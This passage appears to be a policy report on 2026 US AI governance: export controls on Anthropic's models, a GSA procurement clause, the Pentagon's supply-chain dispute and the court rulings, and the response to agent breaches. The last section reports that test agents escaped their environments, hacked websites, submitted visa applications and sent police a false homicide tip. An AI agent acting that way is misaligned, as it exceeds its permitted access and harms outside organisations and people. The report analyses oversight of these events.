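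In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler later said that no interagency review was necessary, which answers the question for is-informed letters in general but less clearly for the emerging technology provision.

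According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), which appeared before the letter became public, Commerce had fairly regularly sent is-informed letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and had often followed them with public restrictions. But it had never sent one as broad as this order, which cut off every foreigner from a product that had been free of export controls. Just Security added that Commerce had given no public reasons for the order and had not explained why it singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk earlier in the year.

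### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal dispute is over what, if anything, Anthropic exports when someone abroad sends its model a question. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote on the legal site Lawfare that there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order. He distinguished three things that Commerce might be trying to control:

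- **The model's weights.** These are the easiest to treat as technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and leave ordinary users alone.
- **Particular outputs.** The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some answers about cyberattacks might qualify.
- **Any remote use of the model.** Rozenshtein thought it far from clear that this is an export. Commerce would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous outputs.

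*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay written after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, focuses on the third theory and finds it weak. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, meaning that the foreign person must receive something that reveals it. Someone who uses Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that all three were still on the BIS website.

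Commerce's best reply is that giving foreign developers access to a model may amount to giving them the technology, because they could train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers extract its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed export rule expressly excludes that version. This is a persuasive reading of the regulations, but it is less reassuring about security, because copying a model by distillation seems more practical than copying a program by reconstructing its source code.

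Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both doubt that remote use alone is an export, so they disagree less than they appear to. The theory about outputs gives Commerce a better argument, but for a narrower order than Lutnick's, which restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build or use. The November rule on rented computing power does not settle the question either, because BIS attached the rule's licence requirement to the chips.

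The Treasury already uses the emergency powers act to stop American companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so the act might be an alternative. But Congress has barred its use to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

No court appears to have ruled on any of this. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued in Washington on 23 June to overturn it. The customer, Legion LegalTech, is an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, among other laws. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed, which left little for an injunction to stop and gave the government grounds to call the case moot.

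### The conditions for lifting the controls

The letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

The letter of 30 June withdrew the licence requirement for both models in return for three commitments. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised officials expanded pre-release access to models that advance the frontier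 in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing. Some of these promises continued work it was already doing.

The order changed how Anthropic releases its models, and the company's commitments still apply now that the shutdown is over. Commerce can restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks those commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for restoring it and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are also secret, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach.

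### Speed without a published standard

The Commerce Department took a model away from all its users three days after launch, apparently on the same day that officials contacted Anthropic about the problem. Few licensing schemes with hearings and published reasons could move as fast. If Fable 5 had given ordinary users a new way to attack hospitals or banks, even a few days' delay could have been very harmful. In that case, the government could reasonably act before explaining why.

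It is hard to say whether this was such a case, because Commerce has not explained what makes a model dangerous enough to restrict. Hoefer describes two standards. Officials could ask how much a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, which would keep restrictions rare. Or they could restrict any model that has a sensitive capability, even if similar models are available. The second standard is easier to administer and lets officials act before a dangerous capability spreads, but it could catch nearly every frontier model.

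If Anthropic's tests are right, neither standard explains why Commerce restricted Fable 5 but left GPT-5.5 on sale. Officials may have feared that a wider bypass would expose the stronger hacking abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. That would be a sensible worry, but they have not published an argument for it.

Kessler told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic may have summarised their view selectively, but the two accounts are still hard to reconcile. Publishing CAISI's findings would have helped explain the discrepancy.

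The secrecy also made it easier to suspect that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with the company, publicly celebrated the order. Anthropic does not object to the government having this kind of power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that officials should be able to block a model with unacceptable risks, provided the law guards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

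### Federal review before release

By May 2026 every major American frontier developer had already agreed to let the government's CAISI evaluate its models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that made this practice more definite. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A May draft had allowed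 up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. But Commerce's treatment of Anthropic gave other developers a strong reason to volunteer. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

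On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI said that it had limited the release at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. The Stack's *OpenAI releases "our strongest model yet"* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access. The Next Web (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved customers one by one, and describes this as the first launch of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA.

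Nobody has reported that OpenAI received an is-informed letter. It seems to have agreed to the delay without one, two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor's models offline. This kind of informal review can affect every frontier developer at once and doesn't require a legal theory about exports. It also leaves nothing for a court to review, because the developer has formally consented.

White House officials went through a draft of the framework with selected companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds, the models covered or the list of trusted partners. Smaller and open-source developers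 worried that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules to their own advantage. Members of Congress called the administration's approach "ad-hoc", Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

In December 2026, federal review before release is still formally voluntary, and no published standard connects a test result to a restriction. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights is gone, so the government would probably impose the next export restriction on a model by letter too. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, began work in October with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which should fall around February 2027. It could propose a more regular process, but because Trump opposes binding rules, developers will probably have to keep negotiating their releases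 in private.

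## Federal buying rules and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Federal agencies buy AI systems as well as regulate them, and a buyer can set terms without having to settle what counts as an export. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts, wrote a standard clause for buying language models. Meanwhile, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give up two of its safety limits. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon shut it out of military work.

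### How a purchase condition spreads

A condition in one federal contract can affect companies that never signed it. The main contractor has to copy many government terms into its agreements with suppliers, which procurement lawyers call flow-down. If an agency buys a document-search tool from a consultancy, for example, the terms may also bind the cloud company that hosts the tool and the developer of the model inside it. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) made this point about a draft of GSA's clause. A purchase condition can also work almost like a general rule if vendors decide that selling one compliant product to everybody costs less than maintaining a separate version for the government.

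AI developers can maintain separate versions of their models, though. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. The usage policy for this work was looser than Anthropic's commercial one and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations. A federal condition on Claude Gov therefore need not change the models that other customers use.

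A developer can also turn down the government's money. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times as much, when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But the government has more bargaining power than the contract's value suggests, because many of Anthropic's private customers also sell to the government. Anthropic told the court that losing all business with federal agencies and defence contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

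### GSA's clause for language models

GSA issued its first draft on 6 March 2026, as part of an update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The draft put several White House instructions into contract language. It took its definition of American AI from M-25-22, an Office of Management and Budget memorandum on buying AI. It also required contractors to supply documents for the impact assessments that a companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires of agencies. Another of these instructions, Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles".

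GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing a request because of its supplier's discretionary policies, but added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A supplier would therefore have had to switch off a filter that enforced its own usage policy, but could apparently have left in place any refusals trained into the model. The draft also required contractors to report within seven days any change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails.

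GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, took comments until 3 August, and issued the final clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 28 September. It took effect on 19 October. The comparison below relies mainly on GSA's March text and on a law firm's analysis, published in Mondaq, of the later versions. The government contractors' association PSC (2026) described the June changes to licensing and foreign ownership, and the trade publication MeriTalk reported the final wording on oversight and foreign influence.

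| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign components | Bans foreign AI systems and any component that a non-US entity makes, develops or controls | Drops the ban and screens foreign ownership according to risk | Tells contractors to maximise use of American systems and to disclose modifications for foreign governments |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals under a supplier's policies | Narrower licence | Licence to use the model |
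| "Unbiased AI" | Commercial efforts to keep the model truthful, neutral and free of "ideological dogmas" | Similar duties, plus a ban on adding partisan bias through training or configuration | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Notice within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected security incident | Any incident affecting a contractor or third party that handles government data | Incidents affecting the model that may also affect government data |
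| Human oversight | Means for officials to oversee and intervene, with summaries of the system's steps, model choices and sources | Disclosure of intermediate steps | "Commercially reasonable" means of oversight and a summary of the steps the system records |

### What industry comments changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia objected that a company that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no relationship with the government. Such a company could not meet the flow-down terms, so contractors would have to exclude its model from federal work. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, said it could not answer for models it did not control. It urged GSA to withdraw the clause and argued that the agency had no authority to write a government-wide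 rule. Other companies warned that they might sell to the government through contracts outside GSA.

GSA conceded many of these points. The final clause applies only where a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. An accounting firm that uses a chatbot in its own back office is exempt. Contractors must pass the clause's terms on only to suppliers that handle government data, so a developer that delivers a model and never sees the data also seems to be exempt. But Palantir's main complaint remains unresolved because, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the main contractor is still responsible for a third party's model even if it does not control that model.

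Contractors need not pass on the rules about foreign origin and control to suppliers of a "fully open model", but GSA's definition requires the weights, training data and code to be public. Most companies that release downloadable models keep their training data private, so those models don't qualify. GSA's separate exception for open-source components may cover some of them.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language with a "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Under the language that remains, contractors must hand over documents on their testing for unbiased AI if officials ask, and the government may evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. An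 agency could probably use the ambiguity to punish a vendor for its politics.

GSA also kept the rule that its clause overrides any conflicting commercial terms, including a developer's usage policy. Whether the clause overrides a particular safety limit depends on how officials read the licence, which is narrower than it was in March.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an authorised departure from the standard purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts. This let it take effect three weeks after release, before the formal rulemaking that GSA has promised. Companies had already commented on two drafts. The process took seven and a half months from first draft to effective date, which is slow compared with BIS's fastest work on chips. Existing schedule contracts take longer because GSA has to modify them. It planned to begin with a refresh on 6 November, according to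 a law firm's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The clause protects agencies' data and gives them more information about the systems they buy, but it has little effect on frontier development. A developer needs permission to use government data to improve its models, but the clause does not restrict its use of other data. A developer whose model does poorly in a government evaluation can still sell the same model to the public.

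### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had few complaints about Anthropic before autumn 2025. The company had obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. When they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, officials asked for a new term that would make Claude available to the military and its contractors for "all lawful uses", regardless of Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of AI to kill without human control.

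In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services, making a term that had been under negotiation a condition for all the military's AI suppliers. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the government exclude its products, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

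#### The Pentagon's reasons

Pentagon officials argued that elected leaders and the law should determine what the military does, and that a supplier that forbids certain uses gains a veto. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would have one. His department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If that is right, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little in practice. But officials could still reasonably object to letting a company set those limits, especially since the two sides might disagree in an emergency about whether a weapon counts as autonomous.

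Pentagon officials also worried about reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call them in real time to seek exceptions to the limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. A commander needs to know before a battle whether the software will work. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it supplies a critical system and keeps control over lawful uses.

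#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said Claude was not ready for either use. Dario Amodei wrote to Michael that the model could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, an agency can lawfully buy or collect many pieces of information about a person, and a model can combine them for millions of people at once. Anthropic also feared that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

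Anthropic denied that it wanted a veto over operations. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He confirmed to the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. He also offered several times to help the military move to another supplier. On reliability, Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence.

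### Two designations and two lawsuits

On 27 February, the day the deadline expired, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic received formal notices on 4 March, eight days after the ultimatum. The Pentagon told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

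Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude risky suppliers from sensitive military computer systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agencies a similar power over a wider range of purchases. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

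Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

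Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one.

### Why the two courts reached different results

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and negotiated over them, which saboteurs do not usually do. She also found that the statute gave Hegseth no power to make defence contractors boycott Anthropic in their other business.

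Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously insert an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that a developer manipulates a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that he accepted Lin's finding of no bad motive as reasonable but thought it irrelevant under the broader law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" alongside the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" and concluding that Congress meant hostile or deceptive conduct.

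Henderson's reading seems more natural, since nearly every supplier determines how its product works. But the majority can point to a difference in wording between two similar laws, and courts usually assume Congress chose different words for a reason. The two rulings are compatible on the statutes alone.

Lin and Katsas disagree about the First Amendment. Lin found that the government had violated it by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum cited its hostility in the press as a reason to distrust it. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Katsas thought the contract dispute fully explained the government's actions, because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the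 company refused an essential term.

Both explanations could be partly true. Anthropic may have lost its military work because it refused the term, and its public criticism of the Pentagon may have made the punishment much harsher. The courts were also reviewing different measures. Katsas considered an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, while Lin considered a ban across the whole government and a boycott by private companies. A contract dispute can explain the exclusion fairly well, but it explains the ban and the boycott poorly.

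The rulings also differ on whether Anthropic can build its military usage limits into Claude. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He noted that restrictions in Claude had already blocked tasks for government users. Lin's order describes one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. She found that the military usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce it technically. Anthropic could presumably train the same limits into a future model, but the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

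On procedure, Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. The D.C. Circuit thought a hearing afterwards was enough. It excused the Pentagon for not giving the advance notice that the 2018 act requires, reasoning that notice would not have changed the decision.

### What remains in force

Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and related enforcement by other agencies. The section 4713 order stands, but it applies contract by contract, as a law firm's analysis in Mondaq explains. A contractor may not use Claude to perform a Pentagon contract that includes the order, but it may generally use Claude for its other customers. The order's reach is less clear when the same software, such as an accounting system, serves both kinds of work, and some contractors may remove Claude altogether to be safe.

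On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

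Michael has not softened his position. The day after Anthropic's stock market debut, he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two in Lin's account of the negotiations, so he may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms.

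### Purchasing power and safety limits

In this dispute, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic thought safe, whereas people who propose procurement as a tool of AI governance usually imagine a government that demands safer products. The pressure did not make Anthropic give up its two limits, but it showed competitors what they might lose by setting similar ones. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

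If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, it could affect far more than military surveillance and weapons. Developers routinely train models to refuse requests for help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, which also counts as manipulation under the majority's definition. An agency would still have to find a national security risk and show that milder measures were not reasonably available before making a designation. But Henderson warned that a contractor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The ruling may also make contractors more careful about discussing disputes with the Pentagon publicly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That would harm safety, because developers often know their models' weaknesses better than their customers do.

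Defence Secretary Hegseth needed only a memorandum to put "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. A successor could use the same power to replace that wording just as quickly with a requirement for independent safety tests.

A government has less leverage over a company when it cannot easily do without the company's product. The military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April, a month after the designation, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how agencies might use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the press reported that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it.

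## The White House task force and the FTC after the 2026 agent breaches

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered outside computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments several times and hacked government websites and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models tried to access government sites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The federal government responded with a voluntary pledge, a new task force and an FTC investigation, but only the FTC used a power that can compel companies to act.

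### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Later White House statements list xAI as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the accord's text. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promised to prevent them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor also assesses it. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure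 that any problems are fixed.

These promises cover training as well as deployment. A pledge limited to products on sale would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. But the companies did not agree on any test result that would require them to stop training or delay a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, at least for now, its own testing method.

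The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, expects this to grow into a self-regulatory organisation. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and which writes and enforces rules for them. Nguyen warns that nobody will trust six AI companies to define safety and then judge their own performance, so he wants public-interest groups and government laboratories to have a formal role. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that FINRA's power comes from a statute. Federal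 law requires most brokers to join it, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business, but an AI company would be free to leave its organisation.

### The demand for incident reports

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

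The task force made its first demand within a week. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and the rest in August. Officials had processed none of them, and the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. The department learned of the first application about five months after it was submitted, though Anthropic may not have known about it much sooner.

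The next day the SI Force issued a statement telling all AI companies to report and fix such incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force's leaders called compliance a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. They later warned that late reports and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

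The directive probably doesn't bind anyone. A White House task force can advise the president and coordinate agencies, but it needs a statute to impose duties on private companies, and its leaders do not appear to have cited one. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the statement also named no penalties or means of enforcement. In an interview on 17 October, eight days after the statement, Clayton said the task force was still working out the reporting process. MeriTalk reported that the task force was "considering" mandatory reporting, which is hard to reconcile with a duty already in force.

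The administration may have had a suitable law in the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to impose his reporting duty. Trump could presumably use it to require incident reports, although companies might challenge such a broad use in court.

Developers still have good reason to comply. Ferguson can investigate them, Michael helps decide who supplies the military, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it could take a model offline in an afternoon. None of these powers depends on the SI Force's statement, but a company that ignored it might expect to face one of them. The directive is therefore more than a request, though a company cannot know in advance what would happen if it refused.

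### The 120-day mandate

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the SI Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. The task force must therefore give Trump recommendations by 12 February 2027, but these will not bind anyone unless he or an agency acts on them. It has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build the reporting system. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan.

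In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor hints at a firmer approach in which outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. That would address a serious weakness of the Accord, under which a company hires its auditor and receives the findings. He also points to existing product liability law and warns against slowing AI development broadly, because foreign competitors would continue theirs.

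### The deadlines for auditors and board committees

On 3 December administration officials met the six signatories and announced dates for carrying out the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's wording, which varies from one step to another:

| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
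| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" |

The companies promised to meet these dates, but no agency set them under a legal power, and the White House announced no penalty for missing one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the Accord "nonbinding" but says the meeting "adds heft" to it. That seems fair. Reporters and members of Congress can check in January whether each company has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have to explain itself. But the December date is only for hiring the auditor, and the White House gave no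 date for finishing an audit.

### The FTC's demands

The FTC had opened its investigation over the summer, before the Accord. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath and to send demands to other organisations.

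A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow such a demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and defying the court's order is contempt. The FTC took a few months to impose this enforceable duty, which is fast for an investigation. But the duty is only to hand over information, so OpenAI and Anthropic can keep training models while their lawyers collect the documents.

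An investigation can also go years without a public result. In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about ChatGPT's false statements about people and the company's data security. More than two years later, the agency had announced no charges.

### How a safety promise becomes enforceable

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone.

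The FTC can enforce voluntary promises. Under Privacy Shield, for example, American companies could choose to promise to protect Europeans' personal data, and the FTC brought cases against those that claimed to comply and did not. It could treat the Accord similarly. If an AI company told customers in February that an independent auditor was checking its safety controls, but had not hired one, the FTC would have a straightforward deception case. The safety frameworks that California requires large developers to publish could also give the FTC specific claims to test.

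Vaguer promises are harder to enforce. A company that says it "will aim to" hold a meeting has not clearly deceived anyone if the meeting is late. The FTC would also have to argue that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier for a claim about ChatGPT's privacy settings than for one about how OpenAI isolates its test agents. Because the FTC can enforce only what a company has said, a cautious company may promise less.

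A practice can be unfair even if the company promised nothing. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The visa applications would probably fail this test, because they did little harm. A breach that exposed people's data or disrupted a service they relied on would be a better case, since the victims of an unexpected attack could hardly have avoided it. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks. The difficulty for the FTC would be showing that the breach injured consumers, and not just the organisation whose system the agent entered.

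### Remedies and delays

Most FTC cases, including those on data security, end in a settlement called a consent order, which often lasts 20 years. Breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. In urgent cases the FTC can also ask a court for a preliminary injunction against a company that is breaking the law or is about to.

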